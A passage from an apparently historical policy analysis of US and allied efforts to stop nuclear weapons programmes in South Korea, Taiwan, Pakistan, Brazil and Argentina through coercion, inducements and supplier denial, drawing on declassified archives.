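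Canada also made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition of selling Seoul a power reactor, and Park agreed in March 1975. The Wilson Center notes that his government did not regard this as the end of its military work, which continued for more than another year and a half.

South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued that the French plant was too small to matter for weapons. Robert Ingersoll, the Deputy Secretary of State, replied that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for two or three bombs. Hahm admitted that the point was "devastating".

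### Threats, offers and two suspected bluffs

By September 1975 the American ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, was asking Korean ministers to cancel the contract for a French reprocessing plant. They answered that the plant was for study, that American inspectors were welcome, and that Japan was buying a much larger one from France. The Korea Times (2008) gives the Korean account of a meeting on 25 September, at which Sneider offered to let Seoul have the Canadian power reactor if it gave up the French plant. When asked why other countries could reprocess, he said that Korea was divided and the plant would affect the balance of power. American cables contain much the same argument, which supports the Korean account on this point.

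On 23 October Seoul refused. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, then proposed to Kissinger that the US warn Seoul that Washington would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, South Korea's second American reactor. Washington would also refuse to let Seoul reprocess American fuel, and would hint that future nuclear cooperation was at risk. In return for cancellation, it would back a shared regional reprocessing centre and help with less sensitive work, such as making ordinary reactor fuel.

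Their plan excluded "threats to our political and security relationship" and left existing fuel contracts alone. But American diplomats were to tell Seoul that cancellation was of key importance to the whole relationship, and a Korean minister could easily have heard that as a threat to the alliance.

Habib and Lord believed that Seoul expected Washington to back down eventually and provide the loans. They also saw "an element of bluff" in the Korean refusal and wanted to keep up the pressure until Seoul faced the risks it was taking. But they worried that their leverage was shrinking, because French companies were discussing reactor sales and Seoul might buy from them instead.

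Sneider had suggested a softer approach, asking Park for a pause of two or three years while telling him that Washington understood his interest in a future nuclear option. Habib and Lord rejected this because it would seem to condone a bomb and might allow Park to demand American help with one later. They kept an unconditional five-year pause in reserve. Their staff estimated that such a pause would delay a South Korean weapon from the early to the mid-1980s, but also saw that Park could use the time to collect American reactor technology and then start reprocessing without breaking his word.

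The State Department's science bureau doubted that Washington should push so hard. It argued that South Korea belonged to the treaty, that the plant would be under inspection, and that Seoul might be building a contingent capability without having decided on a weapon. The department's intelligence bureau answered that Seoul needed the plant whether or not it had decided. The CIA's 1978 conclusion about Seoul's intent was closer to the science bureau's view. The intelligence bureau still had the better policy argument, because a country that already has separated plutonium can build a weapon much sooner after deciding to.

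On 2 December, Kissinger chose to oppose the purchase more strongly. Eight days later, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Sneider told the deputy prime minister that it would have "very adverse implications".

### Why Seoul cancelled

Seoul received bad news that week from SGN as well as from Sneider. Between 10 and 12 December a senior Korean nuclear official met SGN's representative in Japan and asked why the project was late. He learned that the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was withholding approval because he doubted that Seoul's purposes were peaceful.

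Choi and Lee think this mattered a great deal. Giscard wanted American missile technology and an advanced computer, and was moving closer to Washington on nuclear exports. But the French atomic energy commission and its Gaullist allies wanted the sale. Cancelling it himself would have started a fight at home, so he delayed and asked President Ford to make the Koreans withdraw. Kissinger took some care not to offend him. In *State Department telegram 299089*, he wrote that Washington was not trying to shut French companies out of ordinary reactor and fuel sales to Korea.

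By 14 January 1976 the Korean position was softening. In a cable that day, which the U.S. Department of State (1976) passed on to its embassy in Ottawa, Sneider reported a talk with the deputy prime minister, Nam Duck-woo. Nam said his government had come a "long way" towards cancelling, and that the science minister now accepted that reprocessing would cost far too much. He still wanted assurances of American help and asked for more time. Sneider refused to schedule further talks until Seoul had cancelled.

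Nam worried most that Canada would refuse to sign the reactor agreement because of the French plant. The deadline for signing was 26 January, four days after an American delegation was due in Seoul, and he warned that Park's office would blame Washington if Canada refused. Sneider replied that the Canadians made their own decisions, but this was only partly true, since the American and Canadian governments had been coordinating for months.

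Seoul cancelled that month. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that Seoul assured Canada in writing that it was "not pursuing acquisition of the reprocessing facility", and the reactor sale went ahead the next day. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

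Some historians think Park decided quite early to trade the plant away and spent the autumn of 1975 finding out what he could get for it. Nam's request for assurances fits this view, as does Spaniel's model, in which the ability to build weapons is what draws concessions from the other side. If so, Park didn't get a very good deal. American and Korean officials met in February and June of 1976 to discuss further nuclear help, but the talks did not lead to the revised nuclear agreement that Seoul needed to reprocess American fuel.

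Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up once it realised that France would not honour the contract. The January cable suggests that this explanation is too narrow, because Nam was thinking about the Canadian deadline and American help. But by then Seoul had no one else to turn to. The American threat to withhold reactor finance would have been much weaker if France had been willing to replace the Americans.

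### The suspension of Project 890

The cancellation removed the source of plutonium, but the weapons teams carried on for another eleven months. Park suspended Project 890 in December 1976 for rather different reasons. By then the Americans had told senior Korean officials directly that the programme endangered the alliance itself, a threat Habib and Lord had ruled out a year earlier. American military officers had also delivered the warning about nuclear power in person.

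The United States reassured Park as well as threatening him. In August 1975 the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, discussed with him how the American and South Korean armies could stop a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later North Korean soldiers killed two American officers supervising the trimming of a tree at the border village of Panmunjom. Washington sent warships and flew practice bombing runs with B-52s, a larger response than Park had expected. Hayes and Moon think that this display, combined with the warnings, persuaded him to stop.

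CIA analysts gave another reason for Park's decision, which they thought "was strongly conditioned by the poor performance of the ADD" and by the lack of any urgent need for a bomb. A programme that is going badly is easier to give up, so Washington may deserve less credit for the December decision than for the one in January, when Seoul still wanted the plant and had a signed contract for it.

### Where the people and institutes went

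Hayes and Moon's account of the CIA assessment makes it possible to follow most of the programme after the suspension.

| Part of the programme | What Seoul had done with it by June 1978 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead team | Moved its designers to high-explosives work in another part of ADD |
| Chemical warhead team | Moved it to research on non-offensive chemical agents |
| Missile team | Suspended work in December 1976, resumed in September 1977, began test firings in April 1978 |
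| Reprocessing | Gave it to a new fuel institute in 1976, then ordered the institute in 1977 to do only testing of irradiated fuel rods |

The reprocessing work comes closest to having stopped. The new Korean Nuclear Fuel Development Institute had taken it over from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). This looked like renaming and might have worked if Washington had watched only KAERI, but the Americans followed the work to the new institute and insisted on the 1977 limit. Handling used fuel rods still teaches people some of what they would need for reprocessing, but it doesn't produce plutonium.

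The warhead designers are a harder case because their new job was close to their old one. In the usual plutonium bomb, explosives around a ball of metal must go off evenly enough to squeeze it into a smaller ball. The CIA's analysts called this the most difficult part of the design. Engineers practise it with ultra-high-speed cameras and flash X-rays, and can do much of this work without any plutonium. Seoul had bought some of these instruments, and the analysts did not know where it had installed them. The CIA noted that the designers' new work would help if Seoul ever restarted the weapons programme.

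Missile work resumed almost intact. Within a week of taking office, President Carter had ordered planning for the removal of American nuclear weapons from Korea. He was also withdrawing ground troops, and the first 1,000 left in September 1977, the month ADD got permission to restart. Its engineers were modifying the American Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile, to hit targets on the ground. After Washington opposed the sale of a Lockheed propellant plant, ADD bought the manufacturing technology from a French company instead. American officials got ADD to accept limits of 180 kilometres on range and 440 kilograms on the warhead, but in 1978 it was already hoping Park would approve a missile with a range of 300 to 500 kilometres.

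In June 1978, however, after a "careful search of all available information", CIA analysts had no evidence that South Korea was then designing or fabricating a nuclear weapon, had stockpiled fissile material, or was trying to acquire enrichment or reprocessing. I give this considerable weight because the CIA knew the missile programme well enough to describe the propellant. But the same analysts reported that Seoul had bought lasers that might be the start of a small enrichment effort, which is hard to reconcile with their finding on enrichment.

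So the people mostly stayed together in the same agency, and some planners hoped their work would shorten the route to a bomb. But they had no plutonium and no plant to make it. "Displacement under another name" describes the explosives and missile work fairly well. The plutonium work was rolled back, and that mattered more than everything else in the table because no bomb was possible without plutonium.

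When Park suspended Project 890, he told O Won-chol, his secretary for heavy industry, to bring the research institutes under control. Sources disagree about whether O opposed the weapons work. The CIA described him as one of several officials who had turned against it in late 1975 because it endangered the alliance. Sung Gul Hong, a Korean scholar whom Hayes and Moon cite, thinks that O had instead helped to divide the work between KAERI and ADD in the hope of hiding it from the Americans. The reorganisation was an attempt to restrain the scientists if the CIA was right, but may have been an attempt to protect them if Hong was. Park's own papers might settle the question, if they survived his assassination in 1979.

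The next government did more to disperse the programme than American pressure had. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power in a coup, badly wanted recognition from the Reagan administration. In 1981 he shrank KAERI, removed "atomic" from its name and scrapped what remained of the nuclear and missile programmes. Reagan reaffirmed the American commitment to defend South Korea. Because the inducement coincided with a change of leader, it is impossible to tell from this one case whether Park would have taken the same deal.

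### Experiments missing from the archives

Hayes and Moon conclude that even a military dictatorship in South Korea could not run a secret weapons programme without the United States quickly noticing. They are probably right about a programme the size of Project 890, which depended on buying a plant from France. The purchase involved too many foreigners to stay secret.

Smaller work did escape notice. In 2004 South Korea disclosed to the IAEA that government scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. It also acknowledged separating a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, and the government said the scientists had acted without its approval. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not send the matter to the UN Security Council.

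The plutonium experiment took place shortly after Chun's cuts, when the archives make the programme look most finished, and it stayed undeclared for about two decades. No public evidence connects it to Project 890, and a few curious chemists can do a laboratory experiment without a president's orders, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a secret continuation of that project. The same goes for the lasers of the 1970s and the laser enrichment of 2000. But diplomatic archives could not have revealed any of this, because no diplomat knew about it and so none complained.

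Even the records of work that Americans detected are not fully public. In October 2024 the CIA released an interagency study of South Korea's ability to develop a nuclear weapon, with passages still deleted.

### Taiwan's two rounds

Taiwan promised to stop and then started again. Its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which had close ties to the military, ran a Canadian research reactor of the kind South Korea had failed to get, and was building small facilities for handling plutonium. In September 1976, under American pressure, Taipei promised not to reprocess. American officials didn't think a promise was enough, and in 1977 they demanded that Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing facilities and change how it used the reactor. Taiwan largely complied.

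The institute, most of its staff and the reactor survived. Taiwan's reasons for wanting a bomb grew stronger when Washington switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taipei a year later. The institute resumed weapons-related research during the 1980s, and by 1987 it was building shielded rooms in which its staff could have separated plutonium, despite the 1976 promise.

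The second round ended differently because the CIA had a source inside the institute. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director, had been passing it information for years. In January 1988 the CIA helped him and his family leave for the United States, which gave Washington a witness whom Taipei could not easily contradict. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and American officials pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to shut down the reactor that could have supplied the institute's plutonium. Lee did so.

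Taiwan depended on American arms and goodwill in both rounds, so a lack of leverage can't explain why the first settlement didn't last. That settlement, in the 1970s, left the reactor and the people in place and relied on inspectors to notice if their work changed. In the terms of the worked example above, the threatened penalty was large both times, but in 1988 detection was close to certain. Washington also removed the reactor, which made a third attempt much harder.

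### West Germany and Japan

One option for West Germany was to move the work abroad. In 1954 its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on West German territory. The promise did not cover manufacture elsewhere, and in 1957 and 1958 his government discussed joint nuclear weapons work with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended those talks when he came to power in France.

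*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) uses the West German case to dispute the idea that allies stay non-nuclear because they trust American protection. Gerzhoy argues that German leaders persistently doubted that protection and wanted their own deterrent, and that Washington had to threaten to abandon them militarily before they would renounce one. He adds that such a threat works only if the ally depends on its protector and believes that complying will preserve its protection. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969.

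The change of government could also explain why West Germany signed the treaty. Willy Brandt had become chancellor only a month before, and his government wanted better relations with Eastern Europe and was much keener on the treaty than its predecessor. American threats could have limited West Germany's options, with the election determining when it signed. West Germany also kept a good deal of latency. In 1970 it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to develop centrifuge enrichment together, openly and under safeguards.

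Japan kept its technology too. It was about to start a reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1977 when Carter turned against commercial use of plutonium. The fuel was American, so Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. After months of argument, the two governments agreed in September that the plant could handle up to 99 tonnes of fuel over two years while engineers studied less dangerous ways of running it. Japan later adopted a process that mixed the plutonium with uranium, which makes the product less convenient for a weapon, though a capable chemist could separate the two.

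Pressure changed what the Tokai plant made, but Japan continued the work there in the open, with inspectors present. The contrast with their own treatment infuriated Korean officials, and Sneider had reported in 1975 that it "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". American diplomats said that Japan had made its plans earlier, had a larger nuclear industry and didn't border North Korea. These distinctions were reasonable, but by drawing them Washington was in effect telling Seoul that it accepted the technology in countries it worried about less.

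### Was it the alliance or the money?

Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) offers an alternative to Gerzhoy's explanation. Lanoszka thinks alliances are better at keeping states from starting a weapons programme than at ending one, and that allies' economic and technological dependence on the United States has mattered more than military threats. The first claim is close to what Miller found in his statistics on sanctions.

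The South Korean case partly supports both Lanoszka and Gerzhoy. Lanoszka's account fits the January cancellation better, because the American plan expressly left out the alliance and concentrated on a reactor loan. South Korea did depend on American financing. By 1978 it had committed about five billion dollars to reactors like Kori-2, and the American government financed much of that. Gerzhoy's account better fits December, when Korean officials were hearing that the alliance was in danger.

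Carter's troop withdrawals are an accidental test of Gerzhoy's second condition. Park had given up the plant and suspended the programme, but Washington began removing troops anyway. The withdrawal did not depend on what Seoul did about nuclear weapons, so further restraint could not prevent it. CIA analysts warned in August 1977 that withdrawing all US nuclear weapons would strengthen Park's determination to become self-reliant, and the missile programme restarted the following month. This is one case, and other things may have contributed, but the restart is what Gerzhoy's theory would predict.

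Protection without any penalty can leave an ally believing that it is safe to hedge. Officials in Park's office had noticed that American military aid to Israel continued despite widespread suspicion that Israel was building nuclear weapons. They concluded that Washington would object to weapons work in the short term but "eventually recognize and tolerate" it.

Threats and guarantees therefore arguably each encourage secret hedging when a protector uses them alone. An ally threatened with the loss of protection wants a substitute for it, while a comfortable ally expects to be forgiven. The South Korean records support both points, and the combination of threats and guarantees in late 1976 did at least suspend the whole programme for nine months. Taiwan's case limits the argument, because by 1988 Taiwan had no formal American guarantee and the shutdown still held.

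### Washington's change of position on Korean fuel

South Korea has kept asking for the technology it gave up in 1976. Its 2015 agreement with Washington created only a process for seeking permission to reprocess and to enrich uranium up to 20%, though Choi and Lee describe it as allowing both.

Washington still treated South Korea as a possible risk in 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the US Energy Department had kept it on a list of sensitive countries. One anonymous source attributed the listing to Korean officials' statements about nuclear weapons and to a 2023 poll in which 71% of South Koreans favoured building them. That source saw no sign of an actual programme, but another claimed there were serious concerns about secret work. Neither offered evidence that an outsider could check.

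In November 2025 the United States and South Korea issued a joint fact sheet in which Washington supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to their existing nuclear agreement and American law. It left the permission itself to negotiation. Days later, Kim (2025) noted in *South Korea's Flirtation with Nuclear Latency* that the conversation seemed to be moving in a new direction. Only a year earlier, Kim had argued that the United States still disapproved of Korean latency.

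How close this would bring South Korea to a weapon depends on the details. Buying enriched fuel from a plant that it partly owned abroad would bring it little closer. A national enrichment plant could supply its reactors and, after some changes to the piping, produce material for weapons. It would also be much larger than the pilot plant that Washington spent 1975 trying to stop. Inspectors would at least know where the plant was, whereas they did not know where the laser experiment was in 2000.

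## States cut off by their suppliers: Pakistan, Brazil and Argentina

When South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant, it had no other source of plutonium. Foreign suppliers turned down Pakistan, Brazil and Argentina in the 1970s, and all three eventually built their own enrichment plants. They are the clearest candidates for displacement to another technical route, but a refusal could have displaced a programme only if it came before the enrichment work began. A government that was already building centrifuges when its reprocessing deal collapsed was left with one of the two routes it had been pursuing.

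### Pakistan's two routes

Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after India defeated his country in 1971. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), he opened talks on a French reprocessing plant in 1973, a year before India's first nuclear test. The contract followed in 1976.

Richard Cleary, in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), recounts that in August 1976 the Ford administration offered Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft if it gave up the plant. It also warned that the next administration might make an example of the country. Kissinger saw that the threat to withhold arms was weak. The United States had delivered few arms since lifting its embargo on Pakistan in 1975, so a refusal to sell more would leave the country roughly where it already was. South Korea had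 far more to lose because it had American troops and reactor loans.

The Carter administration cut off development aid to Pakistan in September 1977 without announcing it. France, which by then had its own doubts, proposed altering the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could not be used directly in a weapon. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto that July, refused, which convinced the French that Pakistan wanted a bomb. Washington learned at the end of May 1978 that France was pulling out, and Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August.

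The enrichment project was about three years old by then. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and details of suppliers in 1975, when the Dutch already suspected him of spying. *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (Unredacted, 2009) reports that he went to Beijing in September 1976 with the Pakistani delegation to Mao Zedong's funeral and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the stolen technology. American intelligence later found reports from 1977 of Pakistani attempts to import critical components. So Pakistan was already pursuing centrifuges as a parallel route, and the French cancellation can't have caused that. The cancellation may have made the work more urgent, but the declassified American files contain no Pakistani budgets that would settle this.

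Pakistan also continued its plutonium work, on a reduced scale, after losing the French plant. French civil engineers were still at the Chashma site three months after the cancellation, according to the State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978). That autumn, an American official warned that Pakistan could build a smaller and less efficient plant itself. By November 1982, a senior CIA official was briefing White House advisers on a Pakistani reprocessing plant, in a document that Dawn's *Pakistan's nuclear reprocessing will disrupt ties with the US* (2017) reproduces in part.

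### Why Washington noticed late

American analysts had assumed since 1974 that Pakistan would use plutonium. In April 1978, while Khan's buyers were making good progress, the CIA wrote that the odds of any Pakistani explosive programme would "sharply diminish" if the French deal fell through.

The mistake affected the inducements too. Washington was preparing to reward Pakistan for losing one route to a nuclear weapon while Pakistan was making progress on the other. On 2 October 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, that American aid could resume, on the assumption that Pakistan had no intention of developing a nuclear capability. Four days later Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told a senator that Pakistan appeared to be trying to acquire centrifuges.

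British officials had discovered that Pakistan was buying inverters, which supply the high-frequency current for centrifuge motors, through the British operations of Emerson Electric, an American firm. A Foreign Office paper from 1978, summarised in NonproArchive's *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023), suggested telling Pakistan that Britain was introducing general export controls, to limit the damage from blocking this one order. Britain acted in November 1978, but the Wilson Center judges that this was too little and too late. Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the inverters they had already received.

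In January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of the centrifuge plant at Kahuta. Zia called the claim ridiculous and offered to let American experts visit any site. His foreign ministry then withdrew the offer, arguing that India refused inspections too. By March, according to Hummel, neither Zia nor Shahi denied the weapons effort, and both refused to stop it.

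Hummel concluded that export controls would only "buy time" and that nothing but security guarantees against India might persuade Pakistan to stop. Two senior State Department officials proposed a package of $290 million in military and economic aid. Their superiors rejected it, partly because Congress would not pay a country that was plainly building a bomb. Instead, Washington cut off aid again in April 1979, as American law required once a country imported enrichment technology without adequate safeguards.

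In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Zia's support. Carter offered him $400 million, which he dismissed as "peanuts". By the following April, CIA analysts were reporting that officials in Islamabad thought the United States had come to accept their weapons capability. Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb by 1983.

This record is poor evidence that inducements fail, because Washington never offered the one its own ambassador thought might work. It is better evidence about pressure. Washington cut off aid to Pakistan twice, and each time it was offering aid again within about a year.

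China also filled some of the gaps that Western suppliers left. According to Unredacted, Beijing provided uranium hexafluoride for the centrifuges in return for Pakistani help with China's own enrichment programme. As late as September 1979, an American arms control official did not believe China was helping Pakistan's nuclear effort at all.

### Brazil's open and secret programmes

Brazil's enrichment effort began after it failed to get the technology from the United States, which in 1974 also stopped signing new contracts to supply enriched uranium. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil between two and eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Cleary cites a CIA report that the enrichment plant was the main reason Brazil chose West Germany.

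Gerald Ford and Kissinger disliked West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil but did not raise it in their meetings with the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, because they had too much other business with him. Carter pressed harder and sent his vice-president to Bonn, but in April 1977 West Germany confirmed that it would go ahead. Washington did secure unusually broad safeguards, which covered any use of German know-how in Brazil.

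The German programme then failed largely on its own. Its enrichment method, which separated uranium by forcing gas through curved nozzles, had never run commercially and worked badly. Costs rose, Brazil needed less electricity than its planners had expected, and the reprocessing plant was postponed indefinitely.

By late 1978 President Ernesto Geisel had authorised a secret programme outside international safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. Each of the armed services took a different approach, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) describes:

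- The navy worked on centrifuges with a civilian research institute in São Paulo.
- The army chose graphite reactors, which are suitable for making plutonium.
- The air force studied laser enrichment and reportedly also worked on weapon design and a test site.

Only the navy succeeded. Its plants could have produced weapons-grade uranium, although Carnegie reports that they are not believed to have done so.

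Of these projects, the centrifuges look most like a change of technical route, because they came after the American refusal and the German disappointment. The broad safeguards may have contributed, since Brazil would have had to admit inspectors to any plant that used German know-how. But Brazil's interest in centrifuges long predated both events. It obtained a few feeble machines in the 1950s, and the National Security Archive treats that episode as an early case of American efforts to deny the technology.

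President José Sarney announced in September 1987 that Brazil could enrich uranium. The programme had been secret from the public, but the CIA's *President Sarney and Brazil's Nuclear Policy* (1986) had already described its navy, army and air force components. Brazilians celebrated the achievement as home-grown, but documents and interviews published by the Wilson Center show that Brazil had a good deal of foreign help.

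### Argentina's enrichment plant

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required any country that wanted American nuclear fuel or equipment to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, including those it had built itself. Argentina refused, so the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors.

Argentina had chosen power reactors that run on natural uranium, so they kept operating after the cutoff. But it lost fuel for research and for any research reactors it hoped to sell abroad. Its military government responded with a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers.

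Argentina therefore comes closest to showing that supplier denial can lead a state to develop the technology it was meant to prevent. The Act explains only part of this outcome, because the junta had been working to control every stage of the fuel cycle since it took power in 1976.

The head of Argentina's atomic energy commission announced the uranium enrichment plant in November 1983, about three weeks before an elected government took office. According to the CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983), the announcement apparently surprised the incoming government, but Time's *Argentina* reported that American experts had expected something of the kind.

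Argentina could still buy from other sellers. *Heavy water sale to Argentina approved* (The Press, August 1983) reported that Switzerland had already sold it a heavy-water plant. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and Argentina had found it hard to buy in quantity. Argentina was also becoming a supplier. *Argentina*, a CIA study of the country's search for nuclear independence, listed negotiations with Colombia, Ecuador, Romania and China. A customer that masters the technology can later sell it to others, perhaps on looser terms.

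Argentina had unsafeguarded enrichment and reprocessing facilities, but *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order* concludes that it never made the political decision to build a weapon. If so, Argentina had a latent capability to build one, and there is little evidence of a displaced weapons programme.

### How Argentina and Brazil gave up the weapons option

Argentina and Brazil began to reconcile while both were under military rule. A dispute over hydroelectric dams had soured relations since 1966, but *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* describes a marked improvement by May 1980. That month the two countries agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy. In November 1983 Argentina's last military president, Reynaldo Bignone, wrote to his Brazilian counterpart about Pilcaniyeu before the public announcement. The Wilson Center Digital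 Archive has published the letter.

A month after that announcement, Brazil proposed that both countries renounce "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which are technically almost the same as bomb tests. An American congressman had suggested much the same thing in 1977, but the idea had gone nowhere. The Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* suggests that the news of Argentina's progress at Pilcaniyeu may have revived it.

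Civilian rule, which returned to Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, made this openness routine. Argentina's new government brought military programmes under control. In July 1987 its president, Raúl Alfonsín, received his Brazilian counterpart, Sarney, at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney then sent an ambassador to tell him privately about Brazil's enrichment before announcing it, and in April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's centrifuge plant, as the Wilson Center recounts.

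Brazil renounced its secret programme in 1990. The next year Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its inspectors from each country check the other's facilities, so experts from the country with most to fear from cheating do the work. The IAEA makes its own checks in both countries. The arrangement also let both governments accept inspection without seeming to give in to Washington. This mattered in Brazil, because American intelligence had judged in 1983 and 1985 that its leaders were unresponsive to foreign pressure for safeguards.

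Trade gave both governments another reason to settle. They had begun economic integration in the mid-1980s, and in 1991 they founded the Mercosur trade bloc with Paraguay and Uruguay. A nuclear race would have put their integration at risk, along with the foreign credit that both badly needed. No one can say which of these causes was decisive, because they all arose within a few years. But democracy probably wasn't the only cause, since the generals had reached their agreement in 1980, before either country returned to democracy.

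Neither Argentina nor Brazil had to destroy its technology. Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu operated until 1989, and World Nuclear News's *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* describes its formal restart more than two decades later. Brazil's centrifuges have been in use for longer, and they enrich uranium for power-reactor fuel at Resende. The navy programme, which Wikipedia's *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program* dates to 1979, now aims to power a submarine. Much of the old organisation and equipment therefore stayed in use, but openly and for a different purpose.

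South Africa built nuclear weapons and then gave them up. Here too, enrichment came before the refusal, since South Africa announced its own process in 1970, several years before the United States stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor. Foreign refusals didn't prevent it from building six simple bombs, with no more than 400 people and for less than $1 billion. F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled after he became president in 1989, when the reasons for having them were disappearing. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and his government was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, though it kept the uranium from the bombs, under inspection.

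### Kemp's argument against supplier denial

If Kemp is right that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge, supplier denial cannot stop a determined state. Soviet engineers and captured German and Austrian scientists perfected the design in 1953. One of the captives, Gernot Zippe, later reproduced it for the United States, which published his reports between 1958 and 1960. Washington soon began to classify centrifuge research worldwide, but within a decade nine countries had working programmes.

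Kemp writes in his chapter of Sokolski's volume that fourteen of the twenty countries he studied developed machines good enough for weapons work without foreign help. Where he knows the dates, going from nothing to a design ready for mass production took an average of 25 months, give or take 11. The early American and British teams each took about 15 months, had no more than 15 technical staff, and used equipment like that of a college workshop. Australia's team never exceeded six people and took almost six years.

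Kemp estimates that a plant with 5,000 basic machines could produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for a first bomb of the more efficient type. A workshop making 20 machines a day would need 250 working days to build them. At about $1,800 each in 2012 prices, the machines would cost $9 million, though he notes that buildings, pipes and control systems might cost more.

Export controls catch little of this. Inverters are on the control lists, for example, but the British programme ran its first centrifuges on hi-fi amplifiers. If Pakistan had begun with an equally simple design, the argument over the Emerson order might not have mattered. The plans Khan had stolen were for an advanced machine and lacked key manufacturing details. Kemp thinks using them probably made Pakistan slower than it would have been working alone.

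Kemp's figures need caution because his twenty cases are all countries that succeeded, which leaves out any state that tried and gave up. Many of them, such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany, also had strong engineering industries. Kemp partly accepts these limits. In MIT News's *3 Questions*, he said that poor organisation had held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. His argument also depends on the centrifuge being simple, so it does not apply to advanced AI chips.

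### What the delay was worth

A defender of supplier denial can accept most of Kemp's argument and reply that denial was meant to gain time. These three programmes took much longer than 25 months, a figure that covers only the time needed to develop a machine.

| State | Main refusal | Enrichment effort began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | France withdrew its reprocessing plant, 1978 | 1975 | Enough uranium for a bomb, 1983 | About 8 years |
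| Brazil | United States would not provide enrichment technology, by 1975 | 1978–79 | Announced that it could enrich, 1987 | 8 to 9 years |
| Argentina | United States stopped supplying fuel after the 1978 Act | About 1978 | Announced that it could enrich, 1983 | About 5 years |

These durations don't show how much the cutoffs delayed each programme, because nobody knows how long the work would have taken with willing suppliers. A rough estimate is possible for Pakistan. In December 1975 American intelligence thought that Pakistan could have a plutonium weapon as early as 1978 if it had a reprocessing plant. It had enough uranium for a weapon in 1983, so losing the French plant delayed it by five years at most. The delay was probably shorter, since 1978 was the earliest date thought technically feasible.

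The later controls on centrifuge parts seem to have achieved less. In early 1979 American intelligence expected Pakistan to have enough uranium for a test by 1983, or more likely 1984. Pakistan had enough by 1983, despite several more years of Western efforts to block its purchases. But the analysts may already have allowed for those efforts, and Kemp himself accepts that early detection delayed the programme.

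Denial also raised costs, though it is unclear by how much. Brazil paid for an expensive German programme and then for several secret military ones, of which only the navy's worked. This duplication took money and engineers that the government could have used elsewhere.

The value of delaying a programme by a few years depends on what happens in that time. In Argentina and Brazil, the rivalry faded and elected governments took over before either country had made a weapon. Pakistan's quarrel with India continued, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made the United States less willing to enforce its own demands. Export restrictions can't bring about political changes like those in Argentina and Brazil, but they can make it more likely that a programme is still unfinished if such changes occur.

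Denial also gave warning, because Khan's buyers needed foreign parts and attracted attention when they sought them. Washington knew about Kahuta at least four years before Pakistan had enough uranium for a bomb. The Soviet Union, by contrast, built its centrifuges at home, and the United States learned about the first large Soviet plant 34 years after it opened. Kemp worries that successful action against black markets will push future programmes towards simple domestic designs, which would involve few foreign purchases for anyone to notice.

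## What inspectors found in Iraq, Libya and North Korea

Inspectors with legal access can enter buildings, take samples and read a programme's own records. Iraq, Libya and North Korea each let them in for a time, so it is possible to compare what outside governments believed with what was there. Those governments missed a large weapons programme in Iraq during the 1980s, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because of weapons it no longer had.

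### The reactor at Osirak

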